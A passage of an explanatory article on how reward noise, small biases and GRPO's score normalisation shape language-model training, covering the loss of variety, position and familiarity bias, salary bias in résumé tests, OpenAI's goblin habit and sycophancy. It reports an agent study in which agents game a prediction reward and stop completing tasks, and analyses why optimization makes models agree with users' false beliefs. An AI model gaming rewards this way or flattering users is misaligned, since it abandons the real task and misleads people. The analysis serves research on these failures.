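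That result depends on the even reference policy. If the reference policy suggests tea 90% of the time and 52.5% of people prefer coffee, the optimal policy at β = 1 suggests coffee only 10.9% of the time. Xiao and colleagues emphasize this second distortion, in which the KL penalty carries over the reference policy's biases even when the reward model is perfect. They replace the penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The optimal policy then no longer depends on the reference policy, and each answer's probability is proportional to exp(score), which matches the Bradley-Terry split.

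A pure entropy bonus can lead a policy to produce mostly meaningless text, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber good answers. A string that scores 10 points below a good answer is 22,000 times less likely, but a billion such strings would together be far more likely than the good answer. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply their method only to answers that resemble natural language. The method reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for one language model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for another. This divergence measures how closely the policy matches the reward model, whose scores may not reflect what people prefer.

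Slocum and colleagues keep the reference policy but give entropy its own weight, α. The optimal probability is then proportional to

(reference probability)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Setting α to 1 and β to 0.01 almost restores the split in opinion. With the reference policy that favours tea 9 to 1, coffee gets about 52%. In their experiments, intermediate settings worked better than full proportionality, and they suggest that label noise is one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset used, and much of that disagreement may have been random error. If one answer really is better and raters recognize it 63% of the time, a proportional policy gives the worse answer 37% of the time, while a policy trained with β = 0.1 does so only 0.5% of the time. Amplifying the majority helps in that case, but a developer can't tell from the score gap alone whether a 63% majority reflects error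 or taste.

Lost variety can also hurt performance on hard problems. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem where raters favour one approach over another by 60 to 40, but only the less popular one works. A policy that chose approaches in proportion to those preferences would take 2.5 attempts on average to try the one that works. A policy trained with β = 0.1 would take about 59.

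Under a KL penalty, a policy can still give the same answer almost every time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under such a penalty the optimal policy gives every answer some probability, provided the reference policy does, and concludes that it cannot collapse onto one answer or a few. The proof is correct, but the result also holds when the odds against tea are 22,000 to 1, and a user would then have to ask for a drink about 15,000 times to have an even chance of seeing tea.

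Other proposals change what the system produces. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes systems that train several policies to represent different groups, then sample from the mixture or choose the policy that fits a user's stated preference. A system can also present several views in one answer. For example, a policy that always replies "coffee or tea" puts all its probability on one answer, but the user still sees both drinks.

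## How can the training algorithm turn reward noise into a signal?

GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, rescales the scores in each group to have the same spread. When the answers are nearly equal in quality, their scores may differ by only thousandths, mostly because of scoring error. After rescaling, these differences affect the policy as much as differences of whole points would.

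### How GRPO updates a policy

For each prompt, GRPO takes these steps:

1. The current policy produces a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A reward model or a checking program scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in answers with a positive advantage, and lowers it in answers with a negative one. A larger advantage means a stronger push.
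5. A rule called clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20%, in one round. Many versions also include a KL penalty.

The table shows the advantages for four groups of four answers.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.118 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.701, 0.702, 0.703, 0.704 | 0.001118 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
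| 0.700, 0.700, 0.700, 0.701 | 0.000433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0.700, 0.700, 0.700, 0.700 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If every answer gets exactly the same reward, there is no update, but if one answer's reward differs by just 0.001, the update is full-sized. Programmers usually add a tiny constant, such as 0.000001, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This constant has almost no effect unless the standard deviation is about as small.

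Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that in a group of two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the score difference. The better-scoring answer gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether the gap is 0.001 or 10. Best-of-n ignores the size of the gap in much the same way.

This makes a KL penalty less effective at preserving near-ties. Suppose coffee scores 0.001 higher than tea, β is 0.1 and the reference policy is evenly split. The optimal policy under the penalty would suggest coffee 50.25% of the time. With GRPO in groups of two, the average update balances the penalty only when the odds of coffee reach exp(1/β), or about 22,000 to 1, so the policy would suggest coffee 99.995% of the time.

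### The illusory advantage in image generation

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use "illusory advantage" to mean large advantages that come from tiny score gaps. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. Reward models that scored each image separately often gave nearly identical scores to images for the same prompt.

Training with one of these reward models, UnifiedReward, steadily raised the scores while the pictures became unnaturally dark. Scores also kept rising with another, HPSv2, but the pictures became severely oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160. Training with HPSv2 also lowered the generator's score on UniGenBench, the researchers' test of how well pictures match their prompts, from 61.3 to 58.8.

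Wang and colleagues show that, for given score differences, the size of the update is inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation. HPSv2's scores had the smaller spread, and pictures from the model trained on them deteriorated sooner, which fits this explanation. But the two reward models also differ in other ways that could have affected the timing.

The pictures changed in a consistent direction, probably because each reward model had a small bias toward a certain look, which the division amplified. Dividing pure noise would not produce a consistent change, because pure noise has no bias toward any look.

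### Do win rates solve the problem?

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A model compares every pair of images in the group, which takes 28 comparisons for eight images. Each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation as before.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version that kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates. GenEval, in the last column, is another test of whether pictures match their prompts.

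| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from a pairwise comparison model | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| The same, with 10% of comparisons flipped | 67.9 | 70.1 |

Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward scores by 5.8 points on UniGenBench, with gains of about 12 points on both text rendering and logical reasoning. Converting the scores to win rates accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points. The rest came with the switch to a different reward model, which evaluates two images together. However, Wang and colleagues report that the conversion alone greatly reduced the drift toward dark pictures, so it may affect stability more than test results.

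They attribute this stability partly to the wider spread of win rates, which range from 0 to 1. That explanation is incomplete because GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation, as it does scores. Scores of 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704 become win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which give the same advantages as the scores.

Converting scores to win rates changes the advantages when the scores are unevenly spaced. If one of eight images scores slightly above seven almost identical ones, its advantage can reach 2.65. With win rates from eight distinct scores, the top image always gets 1.53. Limiting the effect of outliers could help explain the greater stability.

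Using win rates as rewards doesn't stop noise from becoming a signal when a group's images are equally good, because a forced comparison always produces a winner. The win rates of eight images can't all be equal, since each image would have to win 3.5 of its seven comparisons. If the comparison model picks at random, the win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a clear ranking from best to worst. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives both groups the same spread.

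A small bias in the comparison model, such as a slight preference for dark pictures, would change the generator's style more than random verdicts would. The researchers flipped comparisons at random in their test, so it shows that the method tolerates random noise but not whether it tolerates a small bias.

The average win rate in a group is always one half, regardless of image quality, so no policy can raise the total. Gao, Shi and colleagues prove that GRPO still responds to win rates and even slightly magnifies them. A group of eight excellent images therefore produces as strong an update as a group that ranges from poor to excellent, and training on win rates has no natural point at which small differences stop affecting the update.

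### What happens without the division

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. The variance of a prompt's scores is then roughly the variance in quality plus the variance of the noise. GRPO divides by the square root of this total, so every prompt's advantages have the same variance, even when nearly all of that variance comes from noise.

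For example, the scores on two prompts might both have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. On the first prompt, the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, so noise makes up about 1% of the variance in scores. On the second, the answers are near-ties whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.01, so noise makes up about 99%. Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores makes typical advantages about 1 on both prompts. Without the division, they are about 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Removing it therefore cuts the near-ties' influence to about a tenth, though it doesn't make them easier to rank.

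To test this, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a learned reward on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. Some runs rewarded quality alone, while others rewarded quality multiplied by a measure of how many other answers in the group differed in meaning. An AI judge determined the win rates in the table, and the last column counts the distinct meanings among ten sampled answers.

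| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Different answers in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × variety | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × variety | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved every result except one, which fell by less than its margin of error. But with the quality reward alone, removing it recovered only 0.2 of the 3.2 different answers that training had removed. The division was therefore a minor cause of the lost variety in that case, though it mattered much more when the reward included variety.

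These results fit the noise analysis but don't prove it, because removing the division also changes the size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty, which could affect quality and variety.

Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference when a program checked answers to mathematics problems and gave exact rewards of 0 or 1. Li and colleagues explain that these rewards contain no noise to amplify. Also, in a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation always lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division scales all such groups by fairly similar amounts.

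### Small bonuses whose weight cancels

Adding a small bonus to an exact reward can bring the problem back. Developers might add one to favour clearer reasoning among correct answers, and give it a low weight so that correctness still dominates. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) shows that GRPO can cancel this weight.

One experiment trained small language models on 30 competition mathematics problems without using the correct answers. For each problem, a response earned 1 if it matched the group's most common answer and −1 otherwise. Matching responses also received a bonus b with a weight λ of 0.1, which changed their reward by at most 0.05, so they always scored far higher than the others.

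If all the responses agree, the main reward is the same for each and drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Leaving aside the tiny constant in the denominator, what remains is

advantage = λ × (b − average b) / (λ × standard deviation of b) = (b − average b) / standard deviation of b

The weight λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 changes almost nothing. Without the bonus, the group would have produced no reward-based update.

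In a group with some disagreement, the bonus's weight does not cancel, because the main reward contributes most of the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses agree, and their bonuses are evenly spaced from −0.05 to 0.05. The bonus then creates an advantage gap of about 0.1 between the best and worst of the four. If all eight agree and each of those bonuses occurs twice, the gap is about 2.5, more than 25 times as large.

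Even a meaningless bonus would produce full-sized updates in unanimous groups, so Gwak and Ritter also tested random bonuses. Average accuracy on four tests was 25.5% without a bonus, 26.0% with random bonuses and 27.6% with their best-performing bonus, which rewarded a certain pattern of uncertainty across a response. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the random and best-performing bonuses narrowly includes zero. On a separate test of judging other models' answers, accuracy was 68.0% with either one. The random bonuses did no visible harm in these short training runs, but some of the gain from the best-performing bonus may have come from having updates where there had been none.

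The same cancellation did severe damage in longer runs with AI agents. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent earned a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. It also earned small rewards, totaling at most 0.1 per attempt, when its predictions of its next observation became more accurate.

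Agents often failed every attempt in a group, so much of the variation came from the prediction reward. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 with each. They could be this large because the software pooled every step of every attempt, up to about 200 values, before dividing. The agents learned to make their surroundings predictable and stopped completing tasks. The table gives success rates near the end of training for the 4-billion-parameter model.

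| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, ignoring groups where every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, without the division | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, without the division | 52.6% |
| Random reward of similar variance | 23.4% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, which is strong evidence that the division was a necessary cause. Even after this change, the agents did about as well without the prediction reward as with it.

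The random reward cut the success rate by only about half. Agents couldn't learn to earn more of it, so it interfered with learning without favoring any particular behavior. But they could control prediction accuracy, and the amplified reward kept pushing them in the same direction.

### Training on random rewards

In the extreme case, the reward contains no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards.

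This is surprising because a random reward gives every answer an average advantage of zero. But according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer and harder test.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement to clipping. With a 20% limit, a token with a 1% probability reaches the limit at 1.2%, but a token with a 90% probability can never reach it, because the limit would be 108%. Clipping therefore interrupts increases for rare tokens more often than for common ones. Over many updates, this could strengthen the model's existing tendencies. One of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendencies was to reason in the style of computer code, which may have helped it solve problems.

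In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenged this explanation by repeating the training with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, so clipping cannot be necessary for the gains. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point.

They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is less convincing, because under random rewards the ordinary part changes direction from one update to the next and mostly cancels out. A correction one-seventeenth the size that always pointed the same way would add up to as much as the ordinary part after about 300 updates.

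Another explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a test without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Random rewards may therefore have made the model more likely to recall answers it had memorized.

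Chen and colleagues argue that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains either. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards, before its training became unstable. A smaller Qwen model, possibly also contaminated, did not improve in the same way. These results suggest that contamination is not enough to produce the gains. They don't show that the gains occur without it, because, as Chen and colleagues note, both the original Llama model and the stronger model showed signs of prior exposure to MATH-500.

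Their own explanation is that stronger models benefit because they give fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. Their mathematical model supports only part of this. In it, random rewards disturb training less when most answers are right, which explains why strong models train more smoothly. But the average push toward correct answers is still exactly zero, so the mathematics doesn't explain why accuracy would rise.

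Some of the reported gains may also reflect how researchers measured the models' accuracy before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracies reported in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, to official figures and standardized tests of the same models. If a paper's test settings understate the original model's ability, learning to give answers in the expected format can look like better reasoning.

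The cause of the accuracy gains is disputed, but there is clearer evidence that the algorithm itself can determine how the policy changes. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its answers became less varied with clipping and more varied without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that random rewards with ordinary clipping reduced the variety of answers from models in three families.

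Random rewards can break a tie even without clipping. Chen and colleagues calculate that a policy with two options becomes less balanced on average if the more common option has a probability below about 82%, and more balanced if the probability is above that. A policy that suggests coffee and tea equally often will therefore tend to develop a preference for one of them at random.

Training with random rewards is therefore a useful control. If a new reward improves a model by 20 points and random rewards improve it by about as much, the improvement is not evidence that the new reward measures anything worthwhile.

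## Which small biases have decided between equally good answers in real models?

When options are equally good or nearly so, real models have favored familiar wording, options in certain positions and, in one well-documented case, metaphors about goblins. Researchers have traced some of these biases to the labels or rewards that caused them, and have measured others without finding the cause.

### A preference for familiar wording

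People may prefer text that sounds familiar, even when it is no better. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias. It draws on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to trust text that is easy to read.

To measure familiarity, the researchers used base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training to follow instructions. A base model gives common phrasing a high probability. They took the average log-probability per token as an answer's familiarity and applied it to HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. This gave them 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then fitted the formula

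probability that A gets the higher helpfulness rating = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (familiarity of A − familiarity of B)))

If familiarity made no difference, α would be zero. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more familiar than its rival got the higher rating about 59% of the time.

However, two equally correct answers can differ in quality. One may be better organized or easier to follow, which could make it both more probable under a base model and more helpful. Length could also contribute, because later words in a long answer are often easier to predict and raters may like longer answers. The measured weight therefore probably reflects both bias and real quality.

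Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. This evidence is weaker because they did not match these pairs for correctness, and in one dataset the preferences came from GPT-4.

### How familiarity breaks a tie

Suppose a reward model learns this preference, so that

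learned score = true quality + α × log(reference probability)

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score/β). Since exp((α/β) × log(reference probability)) is the reference probability raised to the power α/β, Zhang and colleagues obtain

optimal probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so only the power matters. The table shows its effect on four equally good jokes that the reference policy produces 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time.

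| α/β | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| 5 | 84% | 15% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 96% | 4% | 0.05% | practically 0% |

The four jokes are equally funny, so they keep their original shares unless the bias is present, in which case the most familiar joke crowds out the rest. Two equally familiar jokes, with exactly the same reference probability, would stay equally likely because the bias would favor neither.

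The measured 0.57 can't go straight into this formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the researchers measured the average per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7.

Even so, the effect can be large, because small differences per token add up over a long text. An answer that is one standard deviation more familiar scores about 0.35 points higher. If the reward model learns that preference exactly, then at β = 0.1 the gap multiplies the more familiar answer's odds under the reference policy by about 33, and those odds may already favor it.

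The derivation also assumes that the base model and the reference policy are the same. The reference policy is usually a fine-tuned model, so its most likely answers may differ from the base model's. If they do, the bias would pull the policy toward text that is typical of the base model rather than of the reference policy.

### Getting the variety back

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no further training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request, which is a particular joke when the user asks for one joke and a varied list when the user asks for a distribution.

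They tested the method on several commercial and open models. The table shows average diversity scores, which run from 0 to 100 and rise as answers become less similar in meaning.

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list without probabilities produced about 60% to 90% of the gain. Human raters saw a similar pattern for jokes but not for stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), stories scored 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with lists and 3.06 with lists that included probabilities. The method uses more computation per request, and smaller models lost some quality with it.

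Typicality bias in preference data cannot explain all the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from one model family, Tulu 3, at successive stages of training. It fell from 45.4 in the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then to 10.8 after preference training with DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore came before any preference training, though some of the base model's variety may have been worthless rambling. With verbalized sampling, the final model's diversity was around 30.

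Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same gradual loss in a simpler task. They asked models to make random choices with stated probabilities, such as a fair coin toss, and measured what share of the choices would have to change to match the target. In the OLMo 2 family, this share was 24% in the base model, 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after DPO and 44% after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. It also rose from 20% to 45% in a Mistral model whose published training included no RLHF.

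Their results support the idea that models keep information about variety that single answers do not reveal. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion-poll questions as 100 different people and added up the replies. By the same measure, the totals differed from the real poll results by 46% on average. When they asked GPT-4o to estimate the distribution of answers directly, the difference was 22%.

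### Choices between equal options

Some tests give a model options that are equal by design, so any consistent preference must come from something other than quality. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built RandomBench, a set of 200 such choices, half in text and half with images. They told seven models to choose at random, switched off written reasoning and repeated every question 50 times.

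The table gives each model's average randomness, from 0 (it always made the same choice) to 1 (it spread its choices evenly). For a choice between two options, a score of 0.6 means a split of about 85 to 15.

| Model | Text, English | Text, Chinese | Images, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
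| GPT 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Features unrelated to quality often decided the choice. Most models favoured the option labelled C when all four options were empty. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose among four pictures of the same rose, it picked the one with a barely visible blur 44 times out of 50 in English and every time in Chinese. In a grid of nine squares, it nearly always chose the middle-right square in English but usually chose the top-left one in Chinese.

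Models still chose unevenly when Greek letters replaced the labels A to D. In one case, Claude chose gamma 86% of the time and Grok 72%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that gamma's frequent use in scientific writing explains this. But gamma is the third Greek letter, as C is the third Latin one, so a preference for the third option could produce the same result.

The averages probably overstate how often models choose without a reason, because some options were not equal. One item labeled an option "Recommended", and another image included an instruction to select B. Following such cues may be reasonable when nothing else separates the options. The test also measures whether a model can behave randomly on request, which is a stricter requirement than choosing sensibly between two good restaurants.

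Jang and colleagues found strong preferences even when models had no list of options to read. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of attempts. Five other model families also favoured particular numbers, but mostly different ones.

### Separating order from content

A model may pick the first of two options because of its content or its position. Showing the pair in both orders separates the two effects. Suppose the content of one option gives it a lead of d in the log-odds, and being listed first adds a bonus of p to either option. Its total lead is d + p when it comes first and d − p when it comes second. The model therefore picks whichever option comes first if p is larger than d, and the same option in both orders if d is larger. For example, a position bonus of 0.5 decides exactly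 the pairs with a content lead below 0.5.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) provide unusually clear evidence that small biases can decide between equally good answers in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked seven open models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk, and showed every pair in both orders.

| Type of pair | Choices decided by position | Average content lead (log-odds) |
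|---|---|---|
| One portfolio clearly better | 0% | 6.1 |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equal value by the fitted formula | 42% | 1.8 |

In 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better, the order of the two never changed the outcome. Order mattered more as the portfolios became closer in value. Even when the two were equal in value, the models chose the same portfolio in both orders 58% of the time. The researchers used a formula fitted to each model's choices to make these pairs equal, so small differences in preference may have remained.

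Buchanan and Foster's results show that position decided 14% of the choices between portfolios that differed in risk and return, so an investor could end up with a riskier portfolio because of the order of the options. This contradicts the argument in their main text that position matters only when the two portfolios are identical and therefore has no economic consequence.

Order effects can also be mistaken for preferences about content. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines tests in which language models chose between a text written by a model and a competing text. Across the tests, position decided between 8% and 84% of the choices, with a median of 40%. In the raw results, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions about 20 percentage points less often than descriptions by other models. That difference disappeared among choices that stayed the same when the order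 of the texts was swapped.

Newer models that reason before answering still show order effects. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models played matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick one of two options and one player wins if the picks match. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the letter listed first 61% to 67% of the time. They showed little preference for the letters themselves, choosing J over F, K over Q and W over Z 48% to 53% of the time.

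Reasoning may make position bias worse for some models. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing, the bias grew stronger in all four, and in one it switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. The models' preferences based on content may also have grown stronger, so position may not have decided more choices.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that strong reward models also show position bias when the text they score contains a list of options, and warns that a policy could learn this bias during RLHF.

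### Job applicants with the same record

Tests with matched résumés show small biases in a more consequential setting. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases. Five language models, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, estimated a salary for each version.

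The average estimate was higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of this difference came from the descriptive phrases, which used words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women to imitate how people often describe them. The researchers then tested the phrases separately from the name, title and pronouns, using 300 résumés and four models. When both versions had the same phrases, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role. Changing only the phrases from female-coded to male-coded raised the estimate in all eight combinations.

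A gap of 1% to 3% would hardly matter between applicants with very different records. But if two applicants have the same record, any difference in their estimates would decide the choice under a rule that always picks the higher one. How often that rule would pick the man depends on how much the estimates vary from one résumé to the next, and Keita and colleagues note that single résumés can differ in either direction.

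The direction of the bias also depends on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models given identical résumés rated the female candidate as more qualified and were more likely to hire her, but recommended lower pay for her. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Rozado tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that nearly all the models favoured female candidates. A model's bias in salary estimates therefore does not show which of two equal applicants it would hire.

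### How the goblins spread

A small habit can start in one part of a product and spread to the rest. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. One goblin in an answer was harmless and perhaps charming, but the habit grew stronger in later models.

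The goblin mentions were mostly in responses to users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. An average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as an average response without that setting. The instructions for this personality included a request for playful language, which explains some of the difference.

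OpenAI then looked for a cause in the rewards by comparing answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Creature metaphors are one way to be playful, so they probably tended to appear in answers that had the intended style.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet during training, creature mentions rose by almost the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The company describes a feedback loop that could spread such a habit further:

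1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in its training answers.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

The habit persisted in GPT-5.5, which mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the model's fine-tuning data, along with unusual numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before it found the cause. Developers therefore added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

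The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. The concentration in one personality, the bias in the reward and the parallel rise without the Nerdy instructions all fit the explanation. OpenAI does not report a training run without the reward, which would have tested it more directly.

The case also doesn't show that a tiny reward difference is enough. OpenAI writes that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which answers with these metaphors scored higher, and it doesn't measure how much higher they scored. The case does show that an incentive can go unnoticed and spread well beyond the setting where developers applied it.

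A feedback loop could in principle build a habit from a much smaller incentive. If a word appears in 0.1% of answers and each cycle raises its odds by half, it appears in about 5% of answers after ten cycles. Whether real training compounds this way depends on how many of a model's answers developers reuse for training and how carefully they filter them.

### Why optimization can increase sycophancy

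Sycophancy can begin with a slight preference in people's comparisons, though it is not a choice between equally good answers. Shapira and colleagues linked the direction of drift to the sign of the score gap in their experiments, and they also derived the exact condition under which more optimization makes a model more sycophantic.

Take a prompt that contains a false belief. The original policy sometimes agrees with it and sometimes corrects it. Applying the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty to both kinds of answer gives

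new odds of agreeing = original odds × (average of exp(score/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(score/β) over correcting answers)

Sycophancy on this prompt increases exactly when the first average is larger than the second. If β is large, so that optimization is weak, the result depends almost entirely on which kind of answer has the higher average score. If β is small, a few very high scores can determine the result.

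For example, suppose a policy agrees with the user half the time and corrects them the other half. Its correcting answers all score 0.1, while 99% of its agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 2, for an average of 0.02. The optimal policy agrees 49% of the time at β = 1, 56% at β = 0.5, and almost always at β = 0.1. A developer who tested only weak optimization would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

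Shapira and colleagues trace the score gap to the labels on pairs of one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. For each pair, let p be the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer. If people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula and there are enough labels, agreeing answers get a higher average score exactly when the average of log(p/(1 − p)) is positive. If 52.5% of people prefer agreement in every pair, the gap is 0.1, the same as between coffee and tea.

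Agreeing answers can have a lower average score than a correcting answer even if people prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose people compare ten equally common agreeing answers with one correcting answer. They prefer nine of the ten by 60% to 40%, but only 1% of them prefer the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall, yet its average log-odds is about −0.1 because the strong rejection of the tenth answer outweighs the slight preferences for the other nine.

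Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. The researchers conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person is likely to hold the mistaken belief.

Measurements suggest that reward models often favour agreement with false beliefs. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a false belief, agreeing answers had a higher average score than correcting ones. The answers came from a model instructed either to endorse the mistake or to correct it, so the scores might differ for answers given without such instructions.

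To stop optimization from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer to such a prompt. A penalty of λ multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(−λ/β). The penalty that exactly restores the original odds is therefore

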